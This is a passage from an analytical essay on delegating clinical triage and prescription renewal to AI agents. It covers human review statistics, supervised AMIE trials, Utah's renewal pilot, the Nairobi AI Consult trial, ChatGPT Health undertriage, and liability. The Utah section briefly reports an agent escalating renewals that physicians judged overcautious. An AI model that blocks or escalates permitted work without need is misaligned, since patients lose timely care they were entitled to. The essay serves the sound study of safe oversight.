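Review also helps less as the agent improves. If the agent's error rate fell to 1% and the reviewer behaved as before, review would raise the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 from 10 to about 24, because the reviewer would have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to change by mistake. Review by this reviewer reduces errors only if the agent is wrong more than about 3.2% of the time.

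These sums count every error equally, so the error rate can fall even when review does little to prevent serious harm. Suppose four of the agent's 40 errors could kill someone, and all four are among the 16 the reviewer misses, perhaps because they look routine. The error rate would still fall to 3.5%, but the review would not have prevented any deaths. A hospital should therefore count serious errors separately.

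It also needs to measure *c* and *w*, which it cannot work out from the approval rate alone. It could do this by occasionally including test cases with known answers, some containing errors, as the trials of automation bias did.

### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on real patients under much closer supervision. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care practice. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, which it framed as topics to discuss with their clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

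A physician watched each conversation through screen sharing on a video call, with their own camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction with the AI caused the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

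Afterwards the supervisor spoke to the patient, answered questions and corrected any mistakes.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but on three occasions a supervisor added something during the chat or at the end. One asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described the patient's past operation as upcoming. Counting only stops therefore misses some useful help, including two remarks about emergencies, which matter most in triage.

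Live supervisors can ask the patient a question the AI missed, but they cannot know how the illness will turn out. Eight weeks after the appointments, researchers reviewed the charts of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis for 88 of them and had put it first for 55. Researchers could identify the ten missed diagnoses only from later tests, appointments and notes.

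The clinician who saw the patient next was a less dependable check than the supervisor. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 appointments, and for 16 of those appointments they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. A hospital that relied on these clinicians to catch AMIE's errors would have had no such check in those 16 cases.

The study also left out many of the patients who would test an agent most. Staff had already decided that none of the participants needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Two people from the excluded groups still took part because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they really wanted to discuss, which became clear during the chat. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have affected what they typed. Brodeur and colleagues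 acknowledge that AMIE's ability to direct real patients to emergency care remains unstudied.

Live supervision also takes a lot of physician time, since one physician can watch only one conversation at a time. Alan Health, a telehealth platform, uses a looser version for its chatbot Mo. A general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The practitioner then reviews the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. A patient could act on bad advice before the reply is rated. Supervising only the conversations in which an agent reports low confidence would save more time, but AMIE's stated confidence did not predict whether its diagnoses were right.

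### What a clean trial period proves

A trial period with no serious errors sounds like strong evidence of safety, but it only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If serious errors occur independently in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly

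*p* = 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives these limits:

| Cases without a serious error | Highest rate the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 250 | about 1.2% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

The Boston supervisors watched 100 conversations and did not have to stop any, so the true rate of conversations that need stopping could be as high as 3% among similar patients.

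The two published versions of the threshold for Utah's first phase would provide different evidence of safety. If physicians check 250 prescriptions in each drug class, as Becker's Hospital Review reports, and find no serious errors in a class, the true rate of serious errors in that class could still be 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 renewals. If they check 250 patients in total, as the contract states, they would check little more than one patient per drug on average, so finding no serious errors would provide almost no evidence about the safety of renewing apixaban in particular.

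The second phase would add much more evidence if physicians reviewed all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, as the contract requires. With no serious errors in either phase, the limit for the whole service would fall to about 0.24%. But Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. If that meant 100 patients, the limit from the second phase alone would be 3%.

Even these limits are optimistic, because they hold only if the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice 60%, a clean record in 250 cases is consistent with a true error rate as high as about 2%. The rule also depends on the cases being independent, but Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Three renewals for one patient provide less information than renewals for three different people, especially if the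 agent has misunderstood that patient's history.

A trial of this size will usually miss rare harms. If one renewal in 1,000 caused a serious injury, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 renewals without an injury. A short trial could still quickly expose an agent that was dangerously wrong in 5% of cases.

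The rule of three also can't show how often clinicians make the same errors. Measuring that requires a comparison group. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a plan by Google and the healthcare provider Included Health to compare conversational AI with standard practice, subject to ethics approval. A randomised trial could show whether patients do better or worse on average, but one with a few thousand participants would still miss harms that affect one person in 10,000, so monitoring for those harms has to continue after the trial ends.

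### Checking after the agent has acted

If a reviewer reads a case only after the agent has acted, how much harm they can prevent depends on how quickly it occurs. If an agent wrongly renews a vitamin for 90 days and a physician notices on day three, the patient has come to little harm. The same delay with an anticoagulant could be disastrous for a patient who has started to bleed. A review the next morning comes too late for an emergency patient whom the agent sent to the back of the queue. It therefore makes sense to require human approval before the agent acts on decisions that can do fast or permanent harm, even when it makes them well on average.

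A sampled audit takes longer still to find a rare error. Suppose an agent renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes the same serious mistake in one of every 500. An auditor who reads 10% of the renewals and recognises every mistake would take five months on average to find the first, and by then about 10 patients would have been affected. At 5%, it would take ten months and about 20 patients. The sampling rate in Utah's third phase falls within this range. An auditor could do better by reading every anticoagulant renewal and very few antihistamine renewals, because an auditor reading a purely random sample spends most of the time on drugs unlikely to hurt anyone.

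Outcome monitoring can reveal harm that every reviewer missed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is tracking safety, adherence, the timeliness of refills, efficiency and cost. Its early statement that there had been no serious incidents was based on reports from Doctronic and the public. Such reports depend on someone linking the harm to the renewal, and a hospital that treats a patient for a bleed may not know that an AI agent renewed the anticoagulant. A more reliable system would follow up every patient, or link renewals to hospital records, and compare the results with those of similar patients who got renewals in the usual way.

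Scheduled appointments can catch harm earlier. For patients who take the steroid prednisone long term, the Office's May memorandum proposes a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that. The physician would check blood sugar, bone density and whether the adrenal glands are still working properly. Patients on anti-clotting drugs would have a review twice a year after their day-90 visit. Examining the patient instead of the agent's paperwork can reveal a problem the agent never asked about.

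Case reviews are badly suited to finding problems in the rules the agent follows. The Office's proposal to remove flecainide from the drug list, for example, followed public criticism of the list by members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards. A reviewer who only checked whether each renewal followed the protocol could have correctly approved every flecainide request without asking whether the drug belonged on the list.

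### Silent tests and logs

Before anyone relies on an agent, a hospital can run it silently on real patients' cases as they arrive, storing its recommendations without showing them to staff or patients. The recommendations therefore can't hurt anyone or influence the clinicians, and the hospital can compare them with the clinicians' own decisions.

Part of the Boston study worked this way, with AMIE writing a management plan for each patient that the researchers hid from both patients and clinicians. Physicians who did not know who had written each plan later rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. The researchers found these weaknesses without any patient following one of AMIE's plans. The test was not fully silent, though, because the clinicians could see AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses, which may have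 shaped their own plans.

A silent test cannot show how staff will react to the agent's advice. It also leaves some disagreements unresolved. If the agent would have escalated a patient whom the nurse left waiting, the hospital must find out what happened to that patient before it can say who was right.

Once the agent is in use, the hospital needs a log to trace its errors. Dinc and Ardic suggest monitoring at three levels. In each encounter, the system should flag missing data, inconsistencies and unreliable recommendations. Across the service, staff should watch the number of alerts, unusual patterns of action and how often clinicians override the agent. Over the longer term, they should look for declining performance and for differences between groups of patients. Dinc and Ardic propose this in a viewpoint article and do not test how many errors it would catch.

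Override rates are especially easy to misread. If clinicians overrule an agent in 8% of cases in January and 2% in June, the agent may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped reading carefully. Planted test cases and a log of how long each review took would help a hospital tell which. The log should also record which version of the agent made each decision and what information it had at the time.

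### Re-testing and stopping rules

A trial's results apply only to the version of the agent it tested. After 50 conversations in Boston, the system became slow, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected only a minimal loss of performance. But if the two models are treated as different agents, each had no incidents in only about 50 conversations, so the true incident rate for either one could be as high as almost 6%.

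Utah faces a similar question. Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have judged some of its escalations overcautious. This would save patients time, but it would also lower the agent's threshold for acting alone, and the results from the first five months came from the more cautious version. The state seems aware of the risk. The Office, quoted in TechTarget, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it isn't in a hurry to reduce it.

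Dinc and Ardic want developers to follow update policies written in advance, and warn that an agent's decisions become harder to reproduce if it keeps adapting without oversight. A hospital could store a few hundred past cases, including all the known failures, and run each new version on them before release to check whether old errors have returned. This would not reveal new kinds of error that the stored cases don't cover, so after a major change the hospital should also run another silent test or go back to requiring human approval before the agent acts.

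A stopping rule specifies in advance what evidence will halt the agent. In the Boston study, the four criteria could end a single conversation, and a planned pause after the first ten patients halted recruitment until staff had read all the data, including the transcripts. The pause was meant to check that the supervision worked. It provided little evidence about AMIE's accuracy, because ten cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate of about 26%. The researchers resumed recruitment without changing the protocol.

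For a whole service, the rule needs a number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it may require changes if the risks it observes warrant them, but that wording leaves open how many errors would be too many. Suppose a state would tolerate one serious error in 500 renewals and decides to pause the agent if reviewers find three in the first 250. The results would be roughly:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of a pause within 250 renewals |
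|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 46% |
| 1 in 50 | 88% |

This rule rarely stops an acceptable agent and usually stops a very bad one, but it would fail more than half the time to stop an agent with five times the tolerable error rate. Pausing after two errors would catch more bad agents but also cause more false alarms. A single death might justify a pause regardless of the number of errors.

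The rule must also specify who can switch the agent off and who will then do its work. If a clinic has reassigned the staff who used to handle renewals, stopping the agent could leave patients without their tablets, so managers may hesitate to stop it.

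## Benefits and harms to patients

Good oversight can limit the harm an agent does, but patients benefit only if the agent also improves their health. The third premise of the argument for fuller delegation is that better or faster decisions make patients healthier.

An AI agent can give better answers without improving care, and care can improve without making patients healthier. The 58-year-old man with chest pressure gets a better answer if the agent assigns him triage level 2 instead of level 4. His care improves only if someone is free to act on that and he gets an ECG within ten minutes instead of two hours. His health improves if he then leaves hospital with less damage to his heart, but the prompt ECG won't help if the pain comes from a strained muscle. Researchers can test answers on written cases in a few days, but to test health they have to follow thousands of patients, so most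 studies test only answers.

### A trial in Nairobi

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patients' health outcomes in a randomised trial at 16 clinics belonging to Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. Clinical officers with a three-year diploma therefore provide much of Kenya's primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult.

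The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with an LLM and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer could not realistically switch between the two ways of working from one patient to the next.

The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and was built into the clinics' electronic record. It automatically checked what the officer typed and returned advice with a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant a critical concern. The officer could follow or ignore the advice, so the tool supported decisions and did not act on its own.

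Between April and July 2025, 9,691 patients joined the trial. Research assistants telephoned them after 3 and 14 days, without knowing which officers had the LLM. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two family physicians independently judged each reported event without seeing the LLM's advice.

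| | With the LLM | Without the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients admitted to hospital or who died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the LLM (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The true odds could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the LLM improved patients' health.

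### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw percentages slightly favour the officers who worked without the LLM, and give an odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted result favours those who worked with it. This can happen when the two groups of patients attend different clinics. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Failures with the LLM | Failures without the LLM |
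|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |

The LLM group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend clinic A, where treatment fails more often in both groups. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The Kenyan groups were unbalanced in a similar way. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the LLM saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. This imbalance could account for the reversal. The adjustment also allows for differences between officers, so a few busy officers with unusually many failures could have contributed.

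The adjusted figure is the better guide to the LLM's effect because it mostly compares patients within the same clinic. The estimate favoured the LLM in 14 of the 16 clinics, although each clinic's own result was very uncertain. But the overall result changed direction after adjustment, so it depends heavily on the adjustment being right. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the LLM group and 29 in the other. That is a small share of the 9,347 patients, but there were only 196 treatment failures, so the missing patients could affect the result.

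### What the trial can and cannot rule out

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Their best estimate is five fewer per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A benefit as large as 10 fewer is therefore possible, but near the edge of that range.

The trial provides much less information about rare harms. Independent reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the LLM, but by the rule of three, zero events in 4,693 patients is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 6 in 10,000. The researchers warn that similar results in the two groups do not prove equal safety. They say that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

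The study also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care or referral, could not consent because of impaired mental capacity, or could not be contacted afterwards. The results therefore provide little evidence about emergency triage, or about patients who may struggle most to describe their symptoms. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them feedback, so it may have had less room for improvement than a clinic without those checks.

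### Better notes and unheeded alerts

The LLM improved the written record. When a panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, the officers with the LLM had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. An earlier study of 40,000 consultations in the same network linked better notes from a nearly identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

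However, officers could copy parts of the LLM's advice into their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect the LLM's writing rather than the officers' thinking. Measures of officers' actions changed less. The trial found no clear difference in whether they prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, started treatment for high blood pressure, or referred malnourished children to a nutritionist. In an analysis not planned in advance, spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the LLM cost to run.

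The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the LLM's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the officers' responses clinically unjustified. Relying too much on bad advice cannot explain most of these, because at most 82 of them were responses to advice the panel judged neutral or unsafe.

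Some officers may have had good reasons that the record did not show, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. But if most of the panel's judgements were right, patients did not benefit from much of the LLM's good advice.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 patients would have 20 treatment failures, better decisions in the consultation could prevent ten of them, and the LLM gives the right advice in eight of those ten. If officers always followed the advice, failures would fall from 20 to 12, and a trial of this size would have a fair chance of detecting the difference. If officers followed only one in five pieces of advice, and partly following a piece of advice had no benefit, failures would fall to about 18.4. A trial would need roughly 115,000 patients in each group to detect that reliably, before allowing for similarities between patients of the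 same officer.

The third premise could therefore hold for decisions that reach patients but not for a tool whose advice clinicians ignore. Letting the LLM act alone would solve that problem, but the LLM would then also act on the 42 unsafe or inappropriate pieces of advice.

### Faster care in three emergency departments

Andrew Taylor and colleagues evaluated a different kind of tool, which recommends an ESI level to triage nurses. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later economic study using the same data, describes how it works. The tool, which is neither an LLM nor an agent, uses age, sex, vital signs, the chief complaint and current medical problems to estimate each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the risk of critical care or surgery is above a set threshold, and otherwise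 chooses between levels 3, 4 and 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, and makes the decision.

The researchers compared about 175,000 visits to three departments in one US health system, from the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department adopted the tool. The departments started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023.

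| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients in level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients in levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Cheng reports in a summary of the evaluation that nurses were also more accurate at identifying patients who needed critical care. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

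The tool might save time by shifting patients out of level 3. Level 3 patients typically wait longest, while hospitals often send levels 4 and 5 to a fast-track area where staff can treat them without a bed. Nurses working without such a tool often miss these simpler cases. Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* reports that triage identified only half of the lower-acuity patients in the Californian study by Sax and colleagues.

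A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because staffing or the mix of patients may have changed at the same time. The staggered start dates help a little, since a single outside event is unlikely to have coincided with all three. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits after adopting the tool, which makes the shorter stays more impressive.

Cutting sixteen minutes from a five-hour visit improves care but doesn't necessarily improve patients' health. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review of uses in healthcare epidemiology, reports a strong association between long emergency waits and worse outcomes. Some of that association may arise because overcrowded hospitals differ in other ways, such as having too few nurses. Time saved also matters far more for a patient with sepsis than for one with a sprained ankle, and a median doesn't show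 which patients had shorter visits.

The hospitals also had a financial reason to value speed. Levin and colleagues report that revenue rose by $15.4 million. They estimate that this added $12.6 million to the operating margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if every extra visit costs as much as the average one. Levin works for Danaher Diagnostics, a medical technology company. A hospital could profit from such a tool without ever finding out whether its patients were healthier.

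### When the alternative is delay or no clinician

An agent that performs worse than a doctor can still help someone who would not otherwise see a doctor. Suppose 50 people at home have symptoms of an emergency. Thirty of them have nobody to ask, and 12 of those 30 would go to hospital anyway. The other 20 people would phone a nurse, who would send 18 of them to hospital. Without a chatbot, 30 of the 50 would reach hospital.

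Suppose all 50 consult a chatbot instead, and it sends 80% of them to hospital. Among the people with nobody to ask, the number who go doubles from 12 to 24. Among those who would have phoned the nurse, it falls from 18 to 16. The total rises from 30 to 40, but care gets worse for people who already had a good source of advice. A health service could avoid this loss by offering the chatbot only when the nurse's telephone line is closed or has a long queue.

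The benefit of speed also depends on how soon a patient needs the drug. A renewal that takes minutes is valuable to someone who runs out of an anticoagulant on a Friday night and would otherwise miss several doses, but it adds little for someone with three weeks of tablets left. Utah's prescription pilot could therefore help its users by very different amounts, and a count of hours saved would not show those differences.

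Access to a clinician is not always enough. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. To help those patients, an agent would have to improve the care itself, because reaching the same care faster would change little.

### What people do with a chatbot's answer

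Patients who consult a chatbot at home have to describe their own symptoms and decide what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being at home with the problem. They then listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

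The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any other source they would normally use, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
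|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and gave the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, whichever model they used. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

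Participants did not benefit from much of the models' knowledge, for two reasons. First, they often left out important details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out necessary information, and participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Second, many participants failed to pick out the right suggestion when they received it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions that participants finally listed were correct only slightly more often.

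The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a written scenario, so they couldn't feel the pain that might have prompted a real patient to mention it. But Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how people would fare, which is a reason for caution about the University of California San Diego chatbot's results with simulated patients.

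### How often ChatGPT Health missed an emergency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the service had undertriaged 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from a very small set of cases, though Digital Health's headline, *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, presented it as a general failure rate.

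The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions and submitted each one to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to an emergency department. Only four of the 60 descriptions were clear emergencies, and they covered two illnesses. A separate test covered four textbook emergencies.

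| Emergency | Responses | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

The 52% error rate comes from 33 errors in the first 64 responses, and 28 of those errors concerned the same asthma attack. Including the textbook emergencies would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses users' emergencies, because the researchers did not choose the cases to match the problems people bring to it.

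The asthma result is still alarming. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health identified a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but said it did not prove respiratory failure and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The models in Srirag and colleagues' triage conversations had a similar weakness. For ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, test results made ChatGPT Health's advice worse because it treated some of the numbers as reassuring.

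It also failed unpredictably with a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose. A banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms, but in none when the description also included normal blood test results, which do not help assess suicide risk. The banner appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts.

Part of the measured undertriage may come from requiring the chatbot to pick one option. In an ordinary conversation, it might advise seeing a doctor tomorrow but going to hospital at once if it becomes hard to speak. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their test could not capture such advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format affected the results, and tests this by rewriting the same cases the way a patient might describe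 them.

A later study still found undertriage when the models could answer freely. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. Of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. With only 50 questions, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. When asked the same questions again about ten days later, the chatbots gave clinically consistent answers 85–94% of the time.

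### One detail in the record

An agent that reads a patient's record may also adopt the opinions of whoever wrote it. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment by Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. Using emergency records from two US hospitals, they paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival but only one of whom later deteriorated. Several LLMs then chose which patient in each pair should have priority. The reference standard was the patients' outcomes rather than a nurse's judgement.

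With neutral records, the models picked the patient who later deteriorated well over half the time. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's record and repeated the test, making 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department reversed a model's correct choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Each figure is the highest for any combination of model and record set, and the effect varied widely between models. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

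A history of frequent visits could be a legitimate clue if frequent visitors are less likely to be seriously ill on average. The experiment also added this detail only to the patient who deteriorated, so it could count harmful switches but not helpful ones. However, a stigmatising description of a frequent visitor did more harm than a neutral one, such as an established patient with several chronic conditions. The difference ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points across the comparisons, and there is no obvious medical reason for the choice of wording to lower a patient's priority.

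*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that stigmatising language skews LLMs' decisions and that clinicians often write it without meaning to. One doctor's irritation could therefore affect a patient's care for years. If an agent lowers the patient's priority because of an old note, the next nurse may take its recommendation as an independent second opinion, even though it partly repeats the first doctor's view.

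### The same error in many hospitals

Hospitals that use the same version of an agent all share its blind spots, whereas blind spots vary among nurses. Suppose 100 hospitals each see one patient a month with the kind of asthma attack that ChatGPT Health underrated. If each nurse has a 10% chance of missing how serious the attack is, about ten patients a month will wait too long, and the number will usually stay between four and 16. If all 100 hospitals rely on one agent, with a 10% chance that it has this blind spot, the expected number is also ten. But the actual number will be either zero every month or 100 every month until someone corrects the agent.

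An accuracy figure averaged over many conditions doesn't show this difference. Second opinions are also less useful when hospitals use the same system, because a patient who goes to another hospital may get the same wrong answer. Buying from different companies helps only if their models make different mistakes, and those that Srirag and colleagues tested tended to make the same mistakes.

A shared error can also be hard for a single hospital to notice. Each hospital in the example sees only one affected patient a month and might blame the delay on bad luck. Someone would have to combine reports from many hospitals to see the pattern. A single correction could then protect patients everywhere, whereas correcting the same error among nurses would mean retraining staff in every hospital.

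Chatbots that the public uses directly reach more people. Digital Health, citing OpenAI, reports that about 40 million US adults a day use ChatGPT for health advice. An error that affected one user in 100,000 would affect 400 people a day.

### Compared with human triage

Human triage also misses emergencies, so these harms don't show that patients would be safer without AI. In the Californian study by Sax and colleagues, about a third of the patients who later needed a critical intervention were not initially assigned to triage level 1 or 2. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* cites a systematic review by Hinson and colleagues, which found several studies where triage identified fewer than 80% of the patients who became critically ill or died in hospital.

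The causes can be similar too. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* describes how a nurse's first impression that a patient is stable can lead to too low a rating. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation also changed more often when family or friends had played down the symptoms (13.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% otherwise). Nearly all the changed recommendations remained clinically acceptable, and only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

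The models may show less racial bias than people. Sax and colleagues found that nurses were more likely to undertriage Black patients, while Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent effect of race in models. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect either, but their results are inconclusive because they are compatible with undertriage being from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common in Black patients than in White patients.

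The fairest comparison for an AI agent is whatever the patient would otherwise use, which may also be software. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker run by NHS 111, England's urgent care advice service. Both chatbots sent all five emergency cases to hospital. The symptom checker sent four and referred the fifth, a patient with a sudden, dangerous rise in eye pressure, to a nurse by telephone. Five cases are far too few to rank the three tools, but they show that replacing an existing tool with a chatbot need not increase undertriage.

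Neither the ChatGPT Health study nor Alexander's account of the UT Southwestern experiment includes results from nurses or doctors on the same cases. Jarrett and colleagues' method would make this comparison fairly easy, since nurses could choose between the same pairs of patients with the same details added. If the frequent-visitor label changed nurses' choices in 15% of pairs, a model that switched in 9.4% would be better for those patients. The same model would put more of them at risk if the label changed nurses' choices in only 3%.

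## Responsibility, liability and regulation

An agent that misses fewer emergencies than nurses do will still miss some, and the patients it fails will want someone to answer for the mistake. The fourth premise of the argument for fuller delegation is that someone does answer for it. But people can answer for a mistake in several ways, and a hospital or a state can provide for one of them and neglect the rest.

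### Cause, blame, payment and explanation

People cause a harm if it would not have happened without something they did. They are morally responsible, in the sense of deserving blame, if they also knew or should have known about the danger and could have acted differently. They are legally liable if a court can make them pay compensation. They have a duty to explain if the patient is entitled to learn from them what happened and why.

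In ordinary medicine, causing harm, deserving blame, owing compensation and owing an explanation are often separate. A nurse who injects a drug that the pharmacy mislabelled causes harm without deserving blame. A hospital usually has to pay for an employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. A surgeon whose patient dies of an unavoidable complication owes the family an explanation but probably no money.

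An AI agent can cause harm, but blame and payment have to fall on people and companies.

### One missed emergency

Suppose the 58-year-old man with chest pressure types his symptoms into a tablet at the emergency department and mentions the sweating only in his last answer. The agent recommends level 4. A nurse approves this 20 seconds later, and the man waits two hours with a heart attack that permanently damages his heart. An investigation finds:

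| | What they did | What they knew or could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sold an agent that gives too little weight to late answers | Its own tests had shown the fault, which it disclosed in a technical appendix |
| Hospital | Asked one nurse to approve 120 recommendations an hour | It could have read the appendix, run a silent test and timed a proper check |
| Nurse | Approved level 4 | The screen showed chest discomfort and normal vital signs, but not the sweating |

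All three helped to cause the harm, because the man would probably have had an ECG sooner if any of them had acted differently. They don't deserve equal blame. The nurse had the least knowledge and control. The hospital could have discovered the fault, and it chose a pace that made errors hard to catch. The developer knew about the fault and could have corrected it for every hospital at once.

Small changes to the facts would change who is to blame. If the developer had warned the hospital plainly, the hospital would deserve more of the blame. If the nurse had walked past the man and seen that he was grey and sweating, the nurse would deserve some. If careful tests had found no fault in the agent and the nurse had checked everything on the screen, perhaps nobody would deserve any, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The man would be just as badly hurt, which is a reason not to make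 his compensation depend on finding someone to blame.

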